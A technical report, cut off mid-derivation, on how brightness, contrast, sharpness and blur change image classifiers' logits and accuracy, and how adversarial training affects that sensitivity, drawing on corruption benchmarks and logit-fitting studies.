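# How brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur change image classifiers' outputs, and what adversarial training does to that sensitivity

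## Brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur, and what is measured when they change

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the research uses two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet in its usual form has 1,000 classes and ordinary photographs. A network that labels nearly all the test pictures correctly may do much worse when someone brightens them, lowers their contrast or blurs them. These changes, called photometric transformations, alter pixel values without moving any object, so a person would normally give the same answer before and after.

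Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to tiny pixel changes that an attacker picks to cause a mistake. It isn't designed for changes in lighting or focus, and Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found no consensus in the literature on whether it helps with them. The concern extends beyond classifiers. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, made a laboratory surgical robot fail every attempt at a mock tissue-removal task by adding changes that mimic shifts in lighting to its video feed. Unlike ordinary lighting shifts, these changes were computed to do harm.

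### The transformations

Let every pixel value run from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity), and write x for the old value and x' for the new one. Brightness has two common definitions:

x' = bx  (multiplication)

x' = x + a  (addition)

Brightness can be changed by multiplying pixel values, which leaves black pixels black and changes light pixels most, or by adding a constant, which changes all pixels equally. Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance*, part of a widely used Python imaging library, uses multiplication, where a factor of 0 gives a black picture and 1 gives the original. Kornia's *Adjustment*, a manual page for another image library, lists both methods.

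Contrast is the spread of the values around their mean m:

x' = m + c(x − m)

A contrast factor c of 0 gives a uniform grey, 1 gives the original image, and anything above 1 increases the differences between pixels. Libraries don't use the name "contrast" consistently. Kornia also has a "contrast" function that multiplies every pixel by the factor, which Pillow calls brightness, so a reported "contrast of 0.5" is ambiguous without the code.

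Both operations can push values outside the permitted range, and the software then clips them, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Here is a row of four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, whose mean is 0.5.

| Operation | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, b = 1.5 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Brightness, a = 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 |
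| Contrast, c = 0.5 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 |
| Contrast, c = 2 | −0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 |

One could undo any of these changes exactly if pixel values were not clipped. At a brightness factor of 2.5, clipping sets the last three pixels of the row to 1 and erases any detail they held. Some of the accuracy that a classifier loses under strong brightening is therefore due to information missing from the image, which no network could recover.

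Sharpness depends on a pixel's neighbours as well. Take a smoothed copy S(x) of the image and mix it with the original:

x' = s·x + (1 − s)·S(x)

A sharpness factor s of 0 gives the smoothed copy, 1 gives the original, and 2 gives a sharpened image, because the formula then adds to each original pixel the amount that smoothing would subtract from it. In Kornia, smoothing gives each pixel a weight of 5/13 and each of its eight neighbours 1/13. If a pixel of 0.7 has neighbours of 0.5, smoothing lowers it to about 0.58 and a factor of 2 raises it to about 0.82. Smoothing uses only adjacent pixels, so a factor of 0 softens a large photograph slightly and a CIFAR-10 picture more noticeably.

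Blur in the stronger sense is a convolution. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the pixels around it, with the same weights at every position and a total weight of 1:

x'(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

The sum runs over the offsets u and v, and the table of weights k is called the kernel. For Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance in proportion to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²), where σ sets the width. For defocus blur, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, the weights are equal inside a disc and zero outside it. Both kinds of blur change edges and fine texture but leave evenly coloured patches unchanged.

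### Logits, probabilities and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Confidence, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it, is the largest of these probabilities.

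A logit shift adds the same constant to every logit, while a logit scale multiplies every logit by the same constant, assumed positive here. They have very different effects, which three classes are enough to show.

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Shift by +3 | 5, 4, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Scale by 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Scale by 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

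Adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(3), which cancels. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the gaps between logits, and therefore the confidence, but not which logit is largest. Guo and colleagues use this to correct overconfident networks by dividing all logits by a single positive number, the temperature, which leaves accuracy unchanged. As the temperature grows, the probabilities of all classes approach the same value.

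If brightening a picture added 3 to every logit, a researcher would measure a large change in the logits but none in the predictions.

### Adversarial training

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, so it can be used to limit how much an attacker may change a picture. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Adding 0.1 to each pixel of the four-pixel row gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2. Adding 0.2 to only one pixel makes both norms 0.2.

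Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the training problem as a minimum over a maximum. Let θ be the network's weights, (x, y) an image with its correct label, δ a perturbation, ε the radius (the size limit on δ), and L the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

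The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, which despite its name increases the loss. Each step of the L∞ version computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. It then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in that direction. The projection cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. Implementations usually also keep the perturbed pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0-to-255 scale that image files use, Mądry and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, starting from a random perturbation. If a pixel has already moved by +7, another upward step would take it to +9, and the projection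 returns it to +8. Under an L2 limit, the step usually follows the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation as a whole.

That radius, 8/255 when pixels run from 0 to 1, is the standard L∞ radius for CIFAR-10. The usual L2 radius is 0.5, and the two allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 radius. But the L2 radius allows a single pixel value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

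In this report, a robust model is a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, normally through adversarial training, and a standard model is one trained only on ordinary images. Training for robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Under a twenty-step attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% correctly.

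### The corruption benchmarks

Most evidence on altered images comes from two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by damaging existing test pictures with fixed recipes. ImageNet-C applies the recipes to ImageNet's validation images and CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-10's test images. There are 15 corruptions:

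- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every picture. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images for each corruption at each severity (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the corruptions, since the aim is to test networks on corruptions they were not trained on. The download also includes Gaussian blur, which is one of four extra corruptions for development work rather than one of the 15.

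The recipes are short enough to read, and they repay it. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, carries an adapted copy of the code with these settings, from severity 1 to severity 5:

| Corruption | Setting | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | amount added | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Contrast | factor c | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
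| Defocus blur | disc radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Gaussian blur (extra) | σ in pixels | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

To change brightness, the code converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, where "value" is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers, and adds the amount to the value alone. This differs from both of the plain definitions. For a grey pixel, it adds the same amount to all three channels. For a coloured pixel, it multiplies all three channels by a common factor, which is larger for darker pixels. Adding 0.2, for example, turns a dull red of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 into 0.6, 0.3, 0.3. Contrast follows the formula given earlier, with a separate mean for each colour channel.

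The brightness recipe only brightens pictures, and the contrast recipe only lowers their contrast. Neither benchmark has a separate test for darkening, and neither includes pictures with raised contrast or sharpening. A good "brightness" score is therefore evidence only about brightening.

Severity numbers do not carry over between the benchmarks either. A contrast setting of 0.4 is severity 1 in ImageNet-C but severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C. At severities 1 to 3, CIFAR-10-C's defocus blur uses a disc with a radius below one pixel, which covers only the central pixel, so the only blur comes from a small Gaussian that the code uses to soften the disc's edge. At severity 1, the original pixel still has about 84% of the weight in each blurred pixel. ImageNet-C's discs have radii from 3 to 10 pixels, so they cover neighbouring pixels too.

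### Three measures of sensitivity

Researchers who call a network "sensitive to brightness" may have any of three quantities in mind.

Logit movement is how far the raw scores travel when the picture changes. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, measure it by fitting. They multiply an image's pixels by a brightness factor, compute the new logits, and look for the one constant that best restores the old ones:

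original logits = altered logits + shift

A separate fit uses original logits = altered logits × scale. The fitting is repeated for each image, and the results are averaged at each brightness factor. The same is done for sharpness. A positive best-fit shift means that the alteration lowered the logits, and a best-fit scale above 1 generally means that it shrank them. For example, if the logits 2, 1, 0 become 1.6, 0.7, −0.5, the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and the best least-squares shift is their average, 0.4. Only the remaining differences, at most 0.1 per class, can change the probabilities. Their size can't be determined from the best-fit number alone.

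Accuracy on altered images is the share that the network labels correctly. Kireev and colleagues, for instance, report it averaged over the five severities. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on altered images, in percentage points.

Mean corruption error, the main ImageNet-C metric, measures accuracy on altered images. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that harder corruptions do not dominate. They then average these ratios over the 15 corruptions and express the result as a percentage, where lower is better. Brightness and contrast are two of the 15 corruptions, and a network can lower its mean corruption error a good deal by improving only on the noise corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images from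 its error rates, including AlexNet's, so it measures the drop in accuracy.

Accuracy and accuracy drop can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose a standard model labels 95% of clean pictures and 80% of altered ones correctly, and a robust model labels 87% and 77% correctly. The standard model is 3 points more accurate on the altered pictures, but its accuracy drops by 15 points, compared with 10 for the robust model. Two studies could use these same four numbers to reach opposite conclusions about whether robust training helps. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "frog" has an accuracy drop of zero, because it scores 10% before and after any corruption.

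This happens with real networks too. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, compared with AlexNet's 100%. Its relative mean corruption error is 105.0%, so although it makes far fewer mistakes on corrupted images, corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

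## What the mathematics of robust training does and does not imply

Adversarial training pushes a network towards the right answer everywhere in a ball of fixed radius around each training image. Most photometric transformations move the image far outside that ball. Adding a constant a to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a change with an L2 norm of a·√3072. A shift of 0.1 therefore has an L2 norm of about 5.5, eleven times the usual radius of 0.5, and an L∞ norm of 0.1, about three times the usual radius of 8/255.

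Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 pictures and their corrupted versions at each severity:

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.26 | 4.59 | 6.85 | 9.01 | 12.95 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.83 | 9.51 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 5.54 | 7.18 | 8.45 | 10.20 |
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.98 |

Only the mildest defocus blur falls within 0.5 on average, and the L2 radius that gave Kireev and colleagues their best overall accuracy on corrupted images was smaller still, at 0.1. The L∞ ball reaches a little further in these particular directions. A radius of 8/255 covers uniform shifts of up to 0.031, and contrast factors down to about 0.94 if no pixel value lies more than 0.5 from the mean. But the mildest brightness setting in CIFAR-10-C already adds 0.05, and the mildest contrast factor is 0.75.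 (Even inside the ball, adversarial training proves nothing by itself, because its attacks can miss the worst perturbation.)

Robustness within the training radius guarantees almost nothing about changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur. Any benefit there is extrapolation, which does sometimes happen. Kireev and colleagues point out that resistance to attacks barely extends past the training radius, yet training with a radius of 0.1 improved accuracy on many corruptions that move images at least ten times that far.

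The distance a corruption moves an image is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier loses. Fog and brightness move images by similar distances, but Kireev and colleagues found that fog reduces accuracy far more. For elastic distortion, the average distance even falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as the severity rises from 1 to 5. The direction of a change matters at least as much as its length. For one kind of change, a theorem covers all directions at once.

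### Random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a classical result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take an image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and suppose that μ is below one half. Then:

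median L2 distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The inequality holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, even though the noise has moved them by about 5.5. These distances differ so much because the noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions and typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one of them. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the noisy copies is therefore 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the clean image.

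The inequality also implies that a network very resistant to attacks on noisy pictures can't make many mistakes on those pictures. If at least half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are more than 0.5 from any error, the error rate at that noise level is at most Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million.

Strictly, this concerns attacks that start from noisy images, whereas adversarial training starts from clean ones. For a linear classifier, the same formula gives the distance from the clean image to its nearest error. Ford and colleagues searched for nearby errors in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that this distance was close to the linear prediction for most test images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also tolerated more noise than the standard model before its error rate reached 1%. This is decent evidence that robustness to attacks and robustness to noise tend to occur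 together in practice.

None of this carries over to a brightness or contrast change, because such a change moves an image to one specific point. For example, a network could misclassify a picture exactly when its average pixel value rises by more than 0.09. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes the average of 3,072 values by only about 0.002, so it practically never causes the error. The nearest error is at an L2 distance of about 5, which is ten times the usual radius, and it is also outside the usual L∞ ball. Yet a uniform brightening of 0.1, which has the same length as the noise, causes the error every time. Such a network is consistent with both the isoperimetric inequality and perfect robustness at the usual radii.

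The same kind of example can be built for contrast. Noise tends to increase the spread of pixel values, so the error rate under noise is almost no guide to the error rate on images with very little spread. Kireev and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may help with many corruptions through a mechanism like the one for noise, because moving the nearest error farther away may also move errors farther away on average. This is plausible for corruptions that resemble noise. For the others, Ford and colleagues call the relationship more complicated, and they found their robust model less accurate than the standard model on contrast and fog.

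### Multiplying an image by a constant

For brightness in its multiplicative form, the structure of the network says more than the training does. Many image classifiers alternate between weighted sums of their inputs and a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose for the moment that no layer adds a constant of its own. Multiplying the input of a weighted sum by b multiplies its output by b, and for positive b the same is true of ReLU:

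ReLU(bt) = b·ReLU(t)

The factor therefore passes through every layer. For a network f with three layers of weights W₁, W₂ and W₃:

f(bx) = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁·bx)) = b·f(x)

Convolutions are weighted sums, so they fit this pattern. Taking the maximum or average over a patch also preserves the pattern, as does adding an earlier layer's output to a later layer's output.

Multiplying the brightness by b then multiplies every logit by b, which changes the confidence but not the class. If the brightness is halved, the best-fit scale that restores the original logits is 2. Unless pixel values clip, changing the brightness doesn't reduce accuracy, whatever the weights are. Adversarial training therefore could not make accuracy more or less sensitive to brightness, although it could change the size of the logits.

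Real networks usually do add constants, called biases. Write β for all the biases together. Working through the layers as before gives an exact rule:

f(bx, with biases β) = b · f(x, with biases β/b)

Brightening a picture changes the predicted class in the same way as shrinking the network's biases, and darkening it has the same effect as enlarging them. For example, suppose a one-pixel picture has value v, and the logits for two classes are 2v and v + 0.3. At v = 0.5 the logits are 1.0 and 0.8, so the network predicts the first class. Halving the brightness changes them to 0.5 and 0.55, so the network predicts the second. When the picture is black, only the biases affect the logits, so the network gives every black picture the same label.

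Normalisation layers also introduce constants, though less obviously. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network normally uses stored averages from training, so the subtraction is a fixed bias and the scaling rule fails. Recomputing the statistics on a batch of images that all have the same brightness factor scales the mean and standard deviation by that factor too, so it cancels almost exactly. Kireev and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which recomputing these statistics improved accuracy on corrupted images. Subtracting a fixed dataset mean from the pixels before the first layer breaks the scaling rule in the same way as a stored mean.

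Per-image normalisation goes furthest. It subtracts the picture's own mean m from every pixel and divides by the picture's own standard deviation s. After a contrast change with factor c, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation have both shrunk by c:

(m + c(x − m) − m) / (cs) = (x − m) / s

If preprocessing subtracts each image's mean and divides by its standard deviation, changing the image's contrast leaves the network's input unchanged, apart from the effects of clipping and rounding pixel values. The same is true of changing brightness by adding a constant to every pixel or multiplying every pixel by a positive constant. One line of preprocessing can therefore remove a sensitivity that adversarial training might or might not reduce, and two robust models with different preprocessing may react quite differently to brightness for reasons unrelated to their robustness.

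Normalisation with a single mean and standard deviation doesn't exactly cancel the benchmark's contrast change, because the benchmark keeps a separate mean for each colour channel. Suppose the red channel's mean is 0.1 above the mean of the whole picture. Lowering contrast shrinks the pattern within the channel but leaves that 0.1 difference unchanged. Normalisation then amplifies the reddish cast along with the faint pattern. The benchmark's brightness change doesn't cancel exactly either, because it multiplies each coloured pixel by its own factor.

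### Why contrast may be different

Changing an image's contrast by a factor c gives x' − x = (c − 1)(x − m), where m is each channel's mean, so the L2 distance is (1 − c) times the norm of x − m. Dividing the distances that Kireev and colleagues measured by 1 − c, with the CIFAR-10-C factors from YAMLE, gives between 11.18 and 11.20 in every case. The average norm of x − m for CIFAR-10 images is therefore about 11.2, or 0.20 per pixel value, and each contrast change leaves c times that amount.

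| Severity | Contrast factor | Norm of what is left | Left per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 8.4 | 0.151 (39/255) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.101 (26/255) |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.081 (21/255) |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.061 (15/255) |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.030 (8/255) |

At severity 5, all the visible content of the image is about as strong as the perturbations that standard L∞ training teaches a network to ignore. A network that has learned to ignore patterns of that strength will tend to ignore much of what is left in the image.

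Unlike a contrast change, a uniform brightness shift without clipping preserves every difference between pixels. The pattern therefore keeps its full norm of 11.2, even though the most severe brightness setting moves pictures further (12.95) than the most severe contrast setting (9.51). The benchmark's brightness change is close to a uniform shift, but it stretches the differences within coloured pixels and clips the brightest pixels.

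Fog acts much like a contrast reduction, because the recipe adds a cloudy texture and then rescales the result to fit the permitted range. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, the rescaling multiplies the original pattern by 0.83 at severity 1 and by 0.4 at severity 5. This would help explain why fog does more harm than a brightness change of similar length, and why Ford and colleagues found the same two exceptions.

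The closest published argument concerns excessive invariance, which means giving the same answer when the content of the picture has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The classifier in the example first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Since MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1, small perturbations rarely move one across 0.5, so the classifier is highly robust in the L∞ norm.

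Suppose a digit's strokes have the value 1 and cover a tenth of a black picture, so that the mean is 0.1. Brightening the picture by adding 0.3 to every pixel leaves the strokes above the threshold and the background below it, so the classifier receives the same digit. A contrast factor of 0.4 lowers the strokes to 0.46, which is below the threshold, so the classifier receives a blank picture, though a person could still read the digit easily.

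Adversarial training can produce something similar on its own. Ford and colleagues discuss the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially, which seems to threshold its input. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) generalize this example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Pixel norms don't match human judgement, so some pictures have a small change that alters their class and a larger change that doesn't. If the training radius is smaller than the class-changing edit, the network may still fail on the larger harmless change, but a radius larger than that edit requires the network to keep the old label even after the picture's class has changed.

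They tested this by editing MNIST digits until people gave a different answer. Among successful edits of at most 0.3 per pixel, an undefended network's output matched the new human label on 33%, and the output of a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3 matched on none. The invariance also extended beyond the training radius, even though resistance to ordinary attacks hardly does. Networks trained at 0.2 were less sensitive than an undefended network to edits of 0.3 or more.

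These edits changed the shapes of digits, so applying the result to contrast is an inference. Lowering contrast shrinks the differences between pictures by the same factor, while the radius stays fixed. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 were enough to move a picture from one CIFAR-10 class towards another. At severity 5, where the contrast factor is 0.15, a change of that size that doesn't alter the channel means shrinks to 4.8/255, well inside the standard radius of 8/255. Demanding robustness at 8/255 around a severity-5 picture is therefore like demanding it at 53/255 around the original, which is probably too much for any classifier that has to tell the classes apart.

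Adversarial training applies only within balls around the training pictures, most of which have normal contrast, so it does not determine how the network responds to a faint pattern on a flat background. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the network has learned a general rule of suppressing weak patterns, which the training encourages but does not require.

Jacobsen and colleagues make a related point about linear classifiers, which multiply the image by a matrix. Sensitivity depends on the matrix's strongest amplification and invariance on its weakest, and the two can vary independently. If a linear classifier has no biases and gives zero for any picture of one flat colour, reducing an image's contrast to a fraction c of its original value multiplies the logits by c. The predicted class therefore never changes, however robust or fragile the classifier is. A bias-free ReLU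 network behaves the same way if its first layer gives zero for flat pictures. So the contrast argument describes a tendency and cannot be a theorem.

The tendency could come from the network's biases. If the first layer's weighted sums ignore flat colour, multiplying contrast by c has the same effect on the predicted class as dividing all the biases by c, which makes them nearly seven times as large at severity 5. A negative bias before a ReLU acts as a threshold that weak inputs fail to cross. Such thresholds would block small perturbations, so adversarial training may favour them, but they would also block weak signals from low-contrast images.

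The size comparison fits L∞ training much better than L2 training. For L∞ training at 8/255, it predicts the most damage at severity 5, where the remaining pattern has shrunk to the size of the radius, and the robust model of Ford and colleagues does fall furthest behind there. For L2 training, the remaining pattern has a norm of 1.7, which is more than three times the usual radius and seventeen times 0.1, the smallest radius Kireev and colleagues tried. They report worse accuracy on contrast and fog even at 0.1, where hardly any of the remaining pattern is small enough to count as a permitted perturbation. Something besides the pattern's size must therefore contribute, possibly its spatial frequency.

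The argument also applies only to the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues note that excessive invariance in a network's decisions implies nothing about its internal layers. They cite work showing that in robust models it is hard to find two pictures of different classes with nearly the same logits. Lowering a picture's contrast could therefore change a robust model's logits a lot, whether or not the model still labels the picture correctly.

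## Direct measurements of how the logits move

Teterwak and colleagues used two methods to test how a robust model's logits relate to contrast, sharpness and brightness. They altered logits and looked at the images that another network rebuilt from them. They also altered images and measured the logits.

### Pictures rebuilt from logits

Teterwak and colleagues mainly compared two ImageNet classifiers, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard one. For each classifier, they trained a generator, a network that takes the 1,000 logits and random noise and produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Alongside it they trained a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones and to check whether a picture matches its logits. The generator learns to produce natural-looking pictures that pass both tests. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

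The generator never receives the original picture, so any particular detail it reproduces reliably must come from the logits. The logits preserved colours, textures, backgrounds and usually the object itself, but not exact positions or whether the picture faces left or right. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images and judged the robust model's closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The panel was small, but an automated measure of visual similarity gave the same ranking.

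Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found something similar in smaller networks. For a given CIFAR-10 picture, they looked for the others whose logits pointed in the most similar direction. In an adversarially trained network, these neighbours had similar colours and shapes even when they belonged to other classes, whereas in a standard network they mostly shared the picture's class but varied in appearance. An adversarially trained network's logits therefore seem to keep more information about a picture's appearance, which may well include its contrast and sharpness.

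Teterwak and colleagues then altered the logits before passing them to the generator, keeping the noise fixed. For the robust model, they added a constant between −0.30 and 0.30 to every logit. The rebuilt pictures changed mainly in contrast and sharpness, although shapes changed a little. In one hockey scene, three players merged into one at the larger shifts. The effect was much weaker for the standard model, with some colour changes at positive shifts and lost content at large negative ones.

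But some of this weakness could come from the standard model's smaller range of shifts, which ran only from −0.10 to 0.10. A wider range would probably not have helped, because larger shifts made its reconstructions lose meaningful content.

Scaling gives a fairer comparison because both models' logits were multiplied by the same factors, from about 0.5 to 2. For the robust model, scaling changed almost nothing but contrast and sharpness. For the standard model, brightness hardly changed except at the extreme factors, and the content changed slightly. A coral reef, for example, took on a different shape. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the direction of the logit vector represents the picture's content in a robust model, while both direction and length represent it in the standard model.

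They judged these effects by eye, and a generator can only learn which pictures and logits occur together. If blurry photographs tend to have small logits for some other reason, such as showing subjects that are harder to classify, the generator will still produce blurry pictures from small logits. Testing whether blur itself changes the logits requires blurring a picture and measuring its logits.

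### Changing the picture and fitting the logits

The study's supplement reports how the logits move as brightness and sharpness change. It plots the averages of the best-fit shifts and scales introduced earlier against the brightness or sharpness factor.

| Alteration and fit | Robust model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, shift | Rises with brightness | Peaks, then falls; much weaker relationship |
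| Brightness, scale | Rises around factor 1, peaks above it | Peaks at factor 1, where the scale is 1 |
| Sharpness, shift | Rises, with much larger values | Rises, with small values |
| Sharpness, scale | Rises, with much larger values | Rises, with small values |

Sharpness produced the clearest difference between the models. According to the text, the robust model's shifts and scales were "much larger", but the caption of the sharpness-scale plot describes the magnitudes as "much smaller" without saying than what. The paper gives these results only as curves, so the difference can't be expressed as a ratio.

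The fits are a usable guide to the size of these effects but not to their direction, because the printed equations appear to conflict with the reconstructions. The equations have the original logits on the left, so a scale that rises with sharpness would mean that sharpening a picture shrinks its logits. But the reconstructions suggest the reverse. Teterwak and colleagues infer from them that the robust model is less confident about blurry, low-contrast pictures, which means smaller logits. They also present the brightness fits as confirming the reconstructions. The simplest explanation is that they ran the fit with the altered logits on the left. Swapping the two sides reverses the sign of every fitted shift without changing its size, and turns a scale of 1.25 into roughly 0.8.

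The fitted scale also confuses changes in the logit vector's length with changes in its direction. Suppose the logits 2, 1, 0 become 1, 2, 0. The vector's length is unchanged, but the best least-squares scale is 0.8, whichever set of logits is fitted to the other. The standard model's brightness curve falls on both sides of factor 1, as would be expected if brightening and darkening mostly changed the direction of its logit vector rather than the length. That would agree with the reconstructions, but the curve alone can't establish it.

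For a ReLU network without biases, the fitted scale would follow the brightness factor or its inverse and never reverse direction. Both measured curves reverse direction, so the constant terms in these networks must affect the scale, unless clipping causes the reversal.

### How far one pair of models can be trusted

The robust ResNet-152 comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, and they did not use ordinary adversarial training. Their method makes the loss close to a straight-line function of the pixels near each training picture. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let γ be the largest error that the straight-line prediction makes anywhere within the radius. Then for every permitted perturbation δ:

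|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ

Training penalises both terms on the right, which limits how much any small perturbation can raise the loss. At an L∞ radius of 4/255, the resulting ResNet-152 correctly classified 72.7% of ImageNet images without an attack and 47.0% under attack. Ordinary adversarial training achieved 69.2% and 39.7%, respectively.

Some evidence supports treating the two methods as similar. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that γ was about as small after training with their method as after adversarial training with a strong attack. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), an adversarially trained ImageNet network and one trained with a gradient penalty both had straight-line errors about a hundred times smaller than a standard network's. But these measurements concern small perturbations, and a sharpened picture lies much further from the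 original, so they don't establish that the two kinds of robust model respond alike to sharpening.

The two ResNet-152s also differ in more than their training objective. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it:

softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(t))

When brightness multiplies the input by some factor, ReLU's output grows by the same factor, but softplus's does not. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises softplus from 1.31 to 2.13, which is less than double. Some of the difference between the brightness curves could therefore come from the activation function rather than robustness.

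The sharpness curves may overstate the effect on ordinary photographs, because smoothing affects small pictures more. Teterwak and colleagues used 64-by-64 pictures, the size their generators produce, whereas ImageNet classifiers normally take pictures about 224 pixels wide.

Comparing one robust model with one standard model can't separate the effect of robust training from these other differences. The study is good evidence that a robust model's logits can respond strongly to sharpness, but much weaker evidence that adversarial training generally causes this.

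### Why logits can move without changing the prediction

A logit shift leaves every probability unchanged, so training has no reason to control it. The gradient of the usual classification loss makes this exact. Let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

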